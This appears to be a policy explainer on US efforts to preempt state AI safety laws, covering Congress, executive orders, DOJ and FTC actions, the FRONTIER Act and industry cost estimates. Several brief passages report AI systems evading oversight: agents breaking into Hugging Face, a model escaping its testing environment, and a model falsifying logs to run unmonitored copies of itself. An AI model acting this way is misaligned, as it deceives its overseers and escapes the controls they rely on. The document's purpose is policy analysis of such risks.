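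Blackburn and Cruz then agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and spare some state laws. Mintz's *Senate Strikes 10-Year AI State Law Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025) explains that states could have kept enforcing general laws that affected AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". That wording would have given companies ample room to dispute state rules, since a rule written for chatbots nearly always burdens chatbots more than other products. IAPP quotes Cantwell calling the compromise "Section 230 on steroids", a reference to the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post.

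Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, in proposing to delete the moratorium. The Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 early on 1 July 2025, with Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed. That margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption, because even Cruz voted to delete the provision once it was clearly lost. Cantwell said the result gave senators time to write a national framework, which could also displace state laws.

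Later that year, Republicans tried to put a moratorium in the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, calls this an "even-less-successful effort". House leaders left the moratorium out in early December, so it never came to a vote. Even if they had kept it, opponents could have filibustered the defence bill in the Senate, unlike the budget bill, which needed only a simple majority.

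### Executive Order 14365

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to act against state AI laws, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its stated policy is to sustain American AI dominance through a "minimally burdensome national policy framework". Its main instructions were as follows.

| Section | Instruction | Deadline | What followed |
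|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The Justice Department creates a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | 10 January 2026 | Task force created on 9 January |
| 4 | The Commerce Department publishes a list of "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Still no list around May |
| 5 | Commerce makes states on the list ineligible for some broadband money, and other agencies consider similar conditions | 11 March 2026 for the broadband rules | Needs the list to take effect |
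| 6 | The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) considers a disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws | 90 days after the list | Needs the list to start the clock |
| 7 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains when its law preempts state rules on AI output | 11 March 2026 | Proposal on 1 July |
| 8 | White House advisers draft a federal law that preempts conflicting state AI laws | None | Framework on 20 March |

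The list of onerous laws matters most, because two other parts of the order depend on it. The list had to include laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs", and laws whose disclosure requirements might violate the First Amendment. The second category could cover the catastrophic-risk laws in California, New York and Illinois, since all three require companies to publish safety plans. The Commerce Department had not published the list when the law firm Jenner & Block (2026) wrote about it in a May newsletter.

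The broadband condition applies only to "non-deployment" funds, the money left once a state has paid for its network. Under Section 5, every agency must also consider attaching conditions to its discretionary grants. Under such conditions, a state with an existing offending law could still receive a grant by agreeing not to enforce the law while the grant lasted.

Section 8 of the order provides for the most powerful tool, a White House legislative proposal that Congress could turn into a statute. The administration released its National AI Legislative Framework on 20 March 2026, but it has no legal force unless Congress acts on it. The order barred Trump's advisers from proposing to preempt lawful state rules on child safety, most rules on data centres, or rules on how states buy and use AI. Catastrophic risk isn't among these exemptions, although the advisers could add other topics.

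Democrats tried to stop the order from taking effect. Six days after Trump signed it, Markey introduced a bill to bar agencies from spending federal money to carry it out, as Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026) reports.

### Why an order can't cancel a state law

An executive order instructs people who work for the president, so the Supremacy Clause doesn't give it priority over state law. Creating a task force doesn't change AI companies' obligations under state law either. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts such an order with the Airline Deregulation Act, in which Congress expressly barred states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services.

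The Justice Department can ask a court to block a state AI law that violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute, but a law's conflict with the president's AI policy is not a legal ground for blocking it. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, overstated the limits on lawsuits when he told MS NOW (*Justice Department launches “task force” to attack state regulation of AI*) that without Congress the president has "no free-standing authority" to challenge state AI laws or punish states for them.

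In a January memo, Attorney General Pam Bondi wrote that the task force would argue that state laws were illegal, unconstitutionally regulated interstate commerce or conflicted with existing federal rules, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. The argument about federal conflict would be hard to use against California's SB 53, because Congress has passed no comparable law on catastrophic AI risk.

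Weiser's objection is stronger on grants. Congress controls federal spending, and an agency can add only the conditions Congress has authorised. The Supreme Court also requires Congress to state such conditions clearly, so that states know what they are accepting. Congress created BEAD in 2021 to extend internet access, and a state could point out that the Senate had since voted 99–1 against tying the programme to AI laws. Trump's order reflects these limits by applying the condition only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". But the threat of losing a grant can still influence a legislature that needs the money now, even if the condition might fail in court.

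An agency can preempt state law by making a binding rule, but only on a subject Congress has authorised it to regulate. The order's FCC clause bears most directly on the frontier laws, because a federal disclosure standard would cover the same subject as California's safety frameworks. But Congress gave the FCC authority over communications such as broadcasting and telephone networks. Since 2024, judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so the FCC would struggle to persuade them that its authority extends to how a company tests an AI model.

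### Do state AI laws burden interstate commerce?

Courts have long inferred from Congress's power over interstate commerce that states may not obstruct that commerce, even when Congress has not acted. Lawyers call this the dormant Commerce Clause. It mainly stops states from favouring their own businesses, but a court can also strike down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate trade clearly outweighs its local benefits.

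According to the order, state AI laws sometimes "impermissibly regulate beyond State borders". The Supreme Court considered a similar complaint in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small enclosures. Almost all the pork that Californians eat comes from other states, so the cost of compliance fell mainly on farmers elsewhere. Pork producers argued that a state law is nearly always invalid if its practical effect is to control business outside the state.

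All nine justices rejected that rule because many ordinary state laws affect people elsewhere, but they split over the balancing test. Six thought courts could still weigh a law's burden against its benefits. Four of those six would have let the producers continue their case on that basis, but the Court dismissed it by five votes to four.

This makes a challenge to SB 53 difficult but not hopeless. The California law applies equally to local and out-of-state companies, and several leading AI developers are based in California. Its main burden is paperwork, and companies can reuse most of it in New York and Illinois because those states' laws use much of the same wording.

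The commerce argument would be stronger against a state law that required developers to change the model itself. A farmer can raise some pigs to California's standard and sell the rest in Texas. An AI company usually trains one model for the whole country, so a change California required would probably reach Texans too. A ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, like the one in the bill Newsom vetoed, would have been much more vulnerable to this argument than the disclosure law he signed.

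### The Colorado lawsuit

The Justice Department's first case concerned Colorado's AI Act, passed in 2024. The act covered algorithms that help decide matters such as who gets a mortgage, a job or a university place. It required the companies that build and use them to disclose information and take steps to prevent discrimination.

On 9 April 2026, before the law took effect, Elon Musk's xAI sued Weiser in federal district court in Colorado, according to Barnes & Thornburg. xAI argued that an AI model is protected expression, LexisNexis' *Trump Administration’s Challenge to CO’s AI Law & More* (2026) reports. The Justice Department joined the suit on 24 April. It had never before intervened in a case against a state's AI rules, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

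The department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues explain in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that the department alleged the law forced developers to discriminate by characteristics such as race and sex. It also objected to an exemption that let developers treat groups differently to promote diversity.

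Weiser agreed the same afternoon not to enforce the law for the time being. The judge took only hours to approve that agreement and the department's request to join the case, and then suspended the case's deadlines (Cole, *Trump’s DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law*). Colorado's legislature repealed and replaced the act before the court ruled on it. Moriarty reports that the new version applies existing federal and state civil rights laws to AI systems.

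Washington got much of what it wanted, because Colorado's original law never took effect. It is hard to say how much the lawsuit contributed, because the state had already postponed the law once, in 2025, and its governor had asked for changes when he signed it.

The case also did not settle whether other state laws would survive. The equal protection argument would be little use against SB 53, which has nothing to do with race or sex. xAI's free-speech argument could apply more widely. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech and misinformation. An AI company could argue that having to publish a safety plan is similar. California could answer that describing a test for biological weapons skills is much less political than taking a position on hate speech.

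### The FTC's theory

On 1 July 2026, almost four months late, the FTC (2026) proposed the statement that Trump had ordered, and its commissioners voted 2–0 to invite comments. Federal law already forbids companies to deceive consumers. The commission argued that AI companies lead people to expect accurate, objective answers, so a company that secretly distorts those answers for ideological reasons may be deceiving its customers. On this theory, federal law overrides a state law that compels the distortion.

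Suppose a state requires the maker of a loan-scoring system to reduce differences between ethnic groups, and the maker adjusts the scores to comply. National Law Review's *Caught in the Middle* explains that, under the FTC's theory, the maker has misled a bank that thought the scores were the most accurate available, even though the state required the change.

But the maker could obey both laws by telling the bank about the adjustment. Moriarty argues that the theory covers what companies claim about their models, so they can build a biased one if they disclose the bias. If a clear notice satisfies federal law, the conflict with state law mostly disappears. Moriarty concludes that the statement provides no meaningful support for preemption.

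The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects more broadly that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026, *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*). The proposal is also somewhat at odds with the FTC's recent decision to set aside an earlier order against the AI company Rytr. DiResta, in *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, cites that decision as a sign that the agency was moving away from enforcement that might burden innovation.

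The FTC's proposed policy statement would not be binding even if finalised, and it would have little effect on laws about catastrophic risk. SB 53, for example, doesn't tell a company what its model must answer. According to Mondaq's *The FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026), the proposal also lets companies limit their models to prevent cyberattacks. Mondaq thinks the proposal might affect other state laws, but those are about discrimination.

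### What reasons does the administration give?

Trump's order presents state regulation mainly as an obstacle in a race with unnamed "adversaries". When he signed it, he said there would be only one winner, probably "the U.S. or China". In the Colorado case, the Justice Department similarly claimed that laws like Colorado's "threaten national and economic security".

The race argument depends on how much a particular law slows companies down. Reporting an incident within 72 hours shouldn't delay the next model. SB 53's requirement on preventing model theft could even help America keep its lead over China.

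The order's most direct argument against state laws is their cost. It describes "50 different regulatory regimes" as a burden, especially for start-ups. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise refers to an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime". Broadband Breakfast counted at least 38 states with AI legislation by January 2026, but most of the AI bills that states considered in 2025 dealt with abuses such as deepfakes or with telling people that they were talking to a chatbot. The frontier laws also have a revenue threshold that exempts nearly every start-up from the laws' main duties.

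The order's other main complaint is that states make companies build "ideological bias" into their models. The only example it gives is Colorado's law, and SB 53 contains nothing similar.

The order does not use the word "catastrophic" or mention biological weapons, loss of control or superintelligence. The FTC's announcement of its proposal doesn't mention catastrophic risk either. The administration could have argued that such dangers are too large for individual states to handle, or that state laws would not reduce them, but it makes neither argument in these texts.

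By autumn 2026, the Justice Department was paying more attention to the dangers of AI, mainly people misusing it. Attorney General Todd Blanche created a Super Intelligence Task Force on 13 October. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that it absorbed the January task force, including its staff and open cases. The old group's "sole responsibility" had been challenging state laws. The new one will also coordinate cases against foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

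Stephen Weiss, one of the new task force's leaders, said the department would strengthen routine reporting on AI's risks and press companies to maintain internal safeguards over how their systems behave. California already requires large developers to report on these risks and safeguards. The task force can still sue California over that law because it also took over the department's civil litigation on AI.

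## What federal rules for advanced AI exist or have been proposed?

Congress has passed no law that requires AI companies to test frontier models, report accidents involving them or keep them off the market. In 2026, federal oversight depended almost entirely on companies' cooperation, with one abrupt exception in June. Bills now before Congress range from one that would create a national version of the state transparency laws to one that would halt AI development.

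### Voluntary reviews and promises

The federal government tests AI models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind work with the centre voluntarily, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The centre can't require them to provide models for testing.

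In early June 2026, Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models (Roll Call, 2026). The National Security Agency leads the reviews, which take place before a model's public release and assess how well it can attack computers (Bullock, 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). The order treats advanced AI mainly as a weapon that the wrong people might obtain. That was a natural response to Anthropic's Mythos model, whose hacking abilities had alarmed Washington that spring. But a cyber review won't show whether a model could help someone make a biological virus, and companies can decline to take part.

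Days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict foreign access to sensitive technology, to bar Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its Fable 5 model. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public altogether. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), calls this a de facto licensing regime. He takes no firm view on whether the decision was wise, but objects that officials had to improvise with powers designed for other purposes and gave the company no due process.

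The White House returned to cooperating with companies on 29 September, when Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump described it as "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

The accord relies on AI companies managing themselves well enough to keep AI under control. Journalists and shareholders can check companies' conduct against their public promises. But OpenAI already had safeguards when its agents broke into Hugging Face, and had failed to run some of them. An accord without penalties gives companies little extra reason to run safeguards that are expensive or slow their work.

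### The June discussion draft

On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a 269-page discussion draft, a text released for comment before a bill is formally introduced. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a bill that would override state AI laws, and Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced Mythos.

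The House draft would have required developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors to check them every six months. It would also have written CAISI into law, with $100 million a year for three years, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. In return, it would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, as Hendrix (2026) explains in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*.

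If Congress had let the law expire, the states would have regained their powers, but the federal audits would have stopped.

Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework proposed so far, but worse than nothing as written. He liked the federal half because a serious AI emergency would probably require federal regulators, who can't build the necessary expertise in a few days. The draft would also let Commerce write detailed rules, such as what counts as a conflict of interest for an auditor. Illinois's law gives no agency explicit power to do this, so he expects auditors there to compete for customers by being undemanding. In California, he says, xAI complies with the law by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only in general terms.

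He objected to the bar on state laws, but would have accepted what he calls one-to-one preemption, in which federal rules on transparency, audits and incidents replace state rules on the same three subjects. The draft's wording was broader, and its phrase "specifically regulating" appears in no existing preemption statute, so nobody could be sure how judges would read it. Trahan's own office gave his objection some support. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the office said the bar would reach a California law that makes developers summarise their training data, and parts of another on watermarking AI content, though neither law is about catastrophic risk.

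Bullock also found two gaps in the federal half. If an auditor reported that a company's safeguards were inadequate, the draft did not clearly require the company to improve them. The draft protected employees who reported a breach of federal law, but not those who reported a serious danger that broke no law.

Other critics rejected the bargain altogether. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, opposed any preemption of states' authority over AI development. A letter from 203 state lawmakers, quoted by Broadband Breakfast, warned that technology companies would "weaponize such a provision in court". The House Democrats' AI commission came out against the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

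The draft's supporters included two technology trade groups and Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, who said America shouldn't regulate itself "into falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws". Her argument supports the bar on state laws better than it supports the rest of the draft, which would have added new federal regulation.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into separate bills so that up to eight House committees wouldn't each have to handle the whole package. The part on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they and four colleagues from both parties introduced on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The Hugging Face breach had become public a week earlier. Houchin cited an AI system that "broke out of its own developer's testing environment" as the kind of incident the bill would bring into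 the open, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers above it in this table.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model and report safety incidents |
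| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years | Register, publish and follow a safety framework, hire an auditor every year, and report risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safeguards are good enough |

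A company must have both revenue and spending to fall into either of the two upper tiers. A laboratory that spent $20 billion trying to build superintelligence in private, and sold nothing, would stay in the lowest tier. It would have to report incidents but wouldn't need a safety framework, and it wouldn't have to report on a model until it released the model. This is a serious gap for anyone worried about an intelligence explosion inside a single company.

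A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system. The Under Secretary could raise the computing and revenue thresholds but not lower them, even though better algorithms keep reducing the computing power that a dangerous model needs.

### Who checks the safeguards?

Under the bill, an auditor checks only whether a company follows its own framework, as in Illinois, while a licensed verifier assesses at least every six months whether the framework is adequate. A company could therefore pass the audit and still fail the verifier's assessment. The Foundation for American Innovation also distinguishes between following a framework and having an adequate one.

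Verifiers would have a strong reason to find faults, because the Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it has approved turn out to lack adequate safeguards. The exception is if the verifier had spotted the problem and recommended a fix that the developer didn't carry out. But only a handful of companies would be large enough to need a verifier, so losing one customer could ruin a verifier, however carefully the rules on conflicts of interest are written.

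Verifiers must apply an unusual standard: safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a one-in-10,000 chance of contributing to an epidemic that kills ten million people, which equals 1,000 expected deaths. The model might pass if its medical research could be expected to save 2,000 lives.

Nobody can measure either number well, so a verifier's decision would depend heavily on their beliefs about AI's future. Someone who shares Dario Amodei's hopes for medicine could approve a very risky model, while someone who agrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky would approve almost nothing. The Commerce Department could reduce this variation by writing rules on methods, but the bill leaves those rules for later.

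Bullock's complaint about weak enforcement still partly applies. After a critical assessment, the developer has 14 days to tell the verifier what it will do, and the verifier then has seven days to comment. The developer can be fined for skipping these steps, but the bill doesn't clearly allow a fine for rejecting the verifier's advice. If the verifier thinks a catastrophe is imminent, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

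The bill also has no whistleblower section, an omission that Americans for Responsible Innovation criticises in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. An employee could report incidents through the confidential channel that the bill opens to any member of the public. But the bill wouldn't stop the company from firing that employee, and the Under Secretary wouldn't have to read the report.

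### A report and an emergency order

The company from the earlier example, whose model falsified its logs to run unmonitored copies of itself, would have to report the incident to the Under Secretary within 72 hours. State attorneys general who had opted in would also receive the report. The company could be fined up to $1 million for each day it failed to report, so hiding the incident for 30 days could cost it $30 million, compared with $3 million under the three state laws combined.

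The bill also counts more events as incidents than those laws do. Stolen model weights qualify even if nobody is hurt, and so does "loss of control" of a model, a phrase the bill doesn't define. OpenAI would have found it hard to argue that the Hugging Face breach wasn't a loss of control. If the bill had been in force, the company's report would have been due by 22 July, three days after the alert that led it to its agents. The deadline might have come weeks earlier if the messages staff noticed in May were enough to establish a loss of control.

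Unlike any state law, the bill lets the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

If the Secretary served such an order on the company on 5 March, judging the danger too urgent for a warning, the provisional order would lapse by 19 April. The company would have until 15 March to ask for a hearing. The Secretary would then have 30 days to decide, and would have to show that the evidence supported the order. A final order issued on 14 April would last until 13 July, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years.

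A court could block the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. That makes sense in an emergency, but a mistaken order could keep a company's main product off the market for weeks before a judge saw the evidence.

The bill is meant to prevent a repeat of the Fable 5 case by making this procedure the only way any federal official, including the president, may restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still try to restrict a model on other grounds, such as ordinary export policy. By September, Trahan was calling existing federal oversight "ad hoc, opaque and blunt" (Whitford, 2026, *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*).

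The FRONTIER Act treats advanced AI rather like aviation, where disasters are possible but competent inspectors can usually see them coming and ground the aircraft. This works if tests reveal the danger while the developer can still turn the model off. It works less well if a model shows no dangerous behaviour until it has copied itself elsewhere, or if the developer has already published the weights, since an order can't delete copies from other people's computers. It also depends on the Commerce Secretary being willing to act. Bullock notes that Howard Lutnick, who held the post in 2026, had generally been sceptical about AI safety concerns.

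### What would happen to state laws?

Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the section is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. This is close to the one-to-one exchange Bullock wanted. States would keep their laws of general application, rules for people and firms that use AI, protections for children, and rules on what state agencies buy.

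California could argue that SB 53's obligations aren't "new" under Section 9 because they predate it, though the sponsors clearly intend to replace them. On its face, Section 9 would override the mild laws that states have passed but leave room for the harsher ones they rejected. It wouldn't cover a state ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, like the one Newsom vetoed, because such a ban isn't about transparency, audits or incident reports. A company would presumably argue that the ban conflicts with the federal system as a whole, and judges would have to decide.

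The narrower bar won over some critics of the draft. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected in June, backed the July bill, according to Capitol Releases. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says the bill would set a uniform national standard and prevent a patchwork of state rules.

But the narrower bar is also permanent. The July text omits the June draft's three-year limit on both the bar and the federal duties. At a panel on 1 December, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia still criticised a three-year bar in the bill, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI", as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. His complaint fits the June draft, but it would be stronger against the July bill, because states would have to wait for Congress to change the law.

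### Trahan's move to a floor

On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill. Section 9 would no longer override state laws that protect people more than the federal act, but it would still override weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). She hadn't released the full text by 29 November, and no public information showed that she had restored a time limit. A limit would matter less under the revised bill, since states could respond to new dangers without waiting for it to expire.

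Under a federal floor, unlike a ceiling, courts would need a way to tell whether a state law is more protective than the federal one. California's 15-day deadline for incident reports is plainly weaker than a 72-hour deadline. But a state might demand reports within 24 hours and fine companies only $10,000 for missing the deadline. A judge who compared the laws clause by clause could keep the state's deadline and discard its fine, while one who compared them as a whole might discard both. Legislators will need to specify in the final text which method applies.

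Companies lose most of what they wanted from preemption if states can add to the federal rules. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told the December panel that the real question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach or not". His group estimates that federal preemption would save the government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption, based on its own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is a weak guide to the cost of a few rules for frontier developers.

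Trahan's revision also does more to address a possible intelligence explosion. It would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The July bill already covers risks from models that a company uses internally, but it doesn't specifically address this kind of research. Obernolte had not endorsed the changes.

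### A pause and a permanent ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, have proposed the strictest response. Their bills, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, would pause advanced AI development, with a threshold of 10^25 operations. They would also permanently ban superintelligence, create a new federal department and add criminal penalties.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the government has to show that a particular model is about to become dangerous, whereas a general pause needs no such evidence about any one model. A pause makes sense to people who think the first clear evidence of danger might come too late, but people who expect AI to be an ordinary technology would see it as very damaging. Supporters can point out that in July, OpenAI took eight days to find out what its own agents were doing. Critics such as Speaker Mike Johnson answer that China would carry on. A pause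 would also delay any benefits from the models.

The threshold is a tenth of the one in the FRONTIER Act. The 25,000 chips in the earlier example would reach it in under 12 days instead of nearly four months, so inspectors would have to watch many more computing centres. The threshold would also quickly become less effective. If algorithms keep improving at their recent pace, a model that needs 10^26 operations today could be trained with 10^25 in one to two years. A pause would therefore also have to cover research on algorithms, which is much harder to detect than a building full of chips.

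The scope of the permanent ban depends on how the law defines superintelligence. Claude Opus 4.8, which did poorly in the independent test of open-ended research, falls well short of Nick Bostrom's definition. A looser definition, such as beating every human at one important task, would include AlphaFold, which does not threaten human control.

Even with a good definition, a developer might learn that it had broken the ban only after training had finished, because nobody can test a model before it exists. A workable ban would probably have to forbid some measurable step in development, such as a very large training run or letting AI systems design their successors unsupervised.

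### Prospects in the new Congress

Any bill that hasn't become law by 3 January 2027 expires, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined package in December. At the end of November, Trahan was still rewriting her version.

Democrats will control both chambers, so the House is more likely to pass Trahan's floor than a ceiling. The Senate will be harder because Democrats will have 56 seats and would need at least four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster. Trump has spent a year trying to weaken state AI laws, so he has an obvious reason to veto a bill that protects the strongest of them. To override a veto, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and roughly 30 House Republicans. Losing Obernolte would make those Republican votes harder to find.

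Democrats also disagree about who should write the law. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker, hadn't ruled out a special House panel on AI, but that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their committees' jurisdiction. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, already has more than two dozen members. It plans to help write bills and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions.

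Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, expects the quickest progress on disclosure, transparency and outside audits, because both large developers and safety advocates support them. A bill limited to those subjects might attract enough Republicans, though it would still have to settle what happens to the state laws. The Sanders and Casar legislation is much less likely to pass while Trump, who calls such fears a hoax, is president.

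States may act before federal rules are settled. Fiefia, who is set to join the Utah Senate, plans to reintroduce his bill on safety plans and incident reports in the coming session. The July version of Section 9 would override most of the bill, but Trahan's minimum standard could let it stand if Utah made it strict enough.

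## Should states or the federal government handle a risk of this size?

Both sides of the preemption dispute base their arguments on how much is at stake. In Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups warned Congress that differing state rules threatened national security. Five months later, more than 130 other groups urged Congress not to restrict the states' ability to act during "the most consequential years this technology will ever have", according to Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Joins Letter Calling on Congress to Reject the Great American Artificial* (2026).

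Whether states or the federal government should handle AI risk depends on who would bear the harm and who is able and willing to prevent it. The size of the stakes can't settle the question. If AI could kill thousands of people or remake the economy, that raises both the value of a good rule and the harm from a bad one, whichever legislature passes it.

### The case for Washington

An AI model trained in California could lead to an epidemic that kills people in Texas. About one in nine Americans lives in California, so if a catastrophe struck evenly across the country, roughly eight in nine American victims would live elsewhere. Congress represents all the American victims, but a state legislature that cared only about its own voters would do too little to prevent the catastrophe, especially if AI companies paid a lot of tax in the state.

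That is a good reason for a federal minimum, which would protect Texans if California did too little, but not for stopping California from doing more. Supporters of preemption can reply that strict rules also affect people in other states. If California delayed a useful medical model, Texans would probably wait for it too, and they have no vote in California. This is a serious objection to a ban or a licensing system, but a weak one to the disclosure and audit laws that states have passed.

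The federal government also has information that states lack. To find out whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, testers need to know which steps in building one are hardest, and the government classifies some of that information. Few states could hire enough specialists even with access to it, and a state that guessed at the hardest steps might demand useless tests.

But a state can require a test without designing it. It could make developers disclose whether federal experts had examined a model and what the company did about the results. Federal expertise also helps only if companies let the experts examine their models, which is voluntary for now. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing for companies, predicts that the new Congress will ask how recent staffing changes have affected the federal testing centre.

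Diplomacy is more clearly a federal responsibility. The Constitution forbids states to make treaties, so only the federal government could promise China that every American company would limit its training runs. State safety rules wouldn't normally prevent such an agreement, since a treaty and the legislation implementing it would override conflicting state laws. But if California had already capped training runs, American negotiators would have less to offer in return for a Chinese cap. This problem is hypothetical so far, because no state has imposed such a cap.

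The White House relied on similar premises in its March framework for legislation. It said the federal government is "uniquely positioned to set a consistent national policy", as quoted in GovCIO Media's *White House AI Framework Prioritizes Innovation, Calls for Fewer Barriers*. The framework would also keep states out of "areas better suited to the federal government", according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*.

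The coalition led by Americans for Prosperity wanted Congress to preempt certain state laws temporarily while it worked on a lasting national framework. For catastrophic risks, this would remove state protections before any federal ones existed. The spillovers, the classified knowledge and the need for diplomacy are all reasons for the federal government to act, but they don't justify stopping the states while it does nothing.

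### Would one rulebook save $600 billion?

The cost of differing rules is the only premise that counts directly against state laws. The $600 billion estimate comes from Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association. CFO Dive notes that the association lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google.

Wagener published two estimates in six months, first in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) and then in CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025).

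| Ten-year estimate | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain for workers using AI | 25% | 15% |
| Rise in AI use thanks to preemption | 20% | 20% |
| Saving on federal contracts | $65 billion | $39 billion |
| Extra economic output | $1.2 trillion | About $3.2 trillion |
| Extra federal tax revenue | $204 billion | $561 billion |
| Total gain to the federal government | $269 billion | $600 billion |

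Most of the second total depends on the assumption that AI will add nothing to GDP for ten years unless Congress overrides state AI laws. Wagener took a forecast from Penn Wharton, a budget research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI would raise American GDP by 1.5% by 2035, and credited the entire gain to this preemption. In his table, GDP rises above the official baseline if Congress overrides the state laws.

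That is very hard to believe, since companies were already using AI while states were passing these laws. Wagener is more cautious in his text than in his table. He writes that without preemption, adoption would probably "slow significantly" and most of the benefits would arrive after the ten years, so some would still arrive within that period. If state laws held back a tenth of the gain, the extra tax revenue from preemption would be about $56 billion.

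The estimated saving on contracts is doubtful too. Wagener multiplies a 15% productivity gain by a 20% rise in AI use to get 3%, then applies that to $1.3 trillion of spending on professional services. That calculation is right only if AI use rises by 20 percentage points. If 40% of contractors' staff use AI and that share rises by a fifth, to 48%, productivity rises by 1.2% and the saving is about $16 billion. He also leaves out any benefits of state laws, which might prevent fraud or injuries.

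Wagener's count of 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 also leaves out the frontier laws. His data was updated in July of that year, before the governors of California, New York and Illinois signed theirs.

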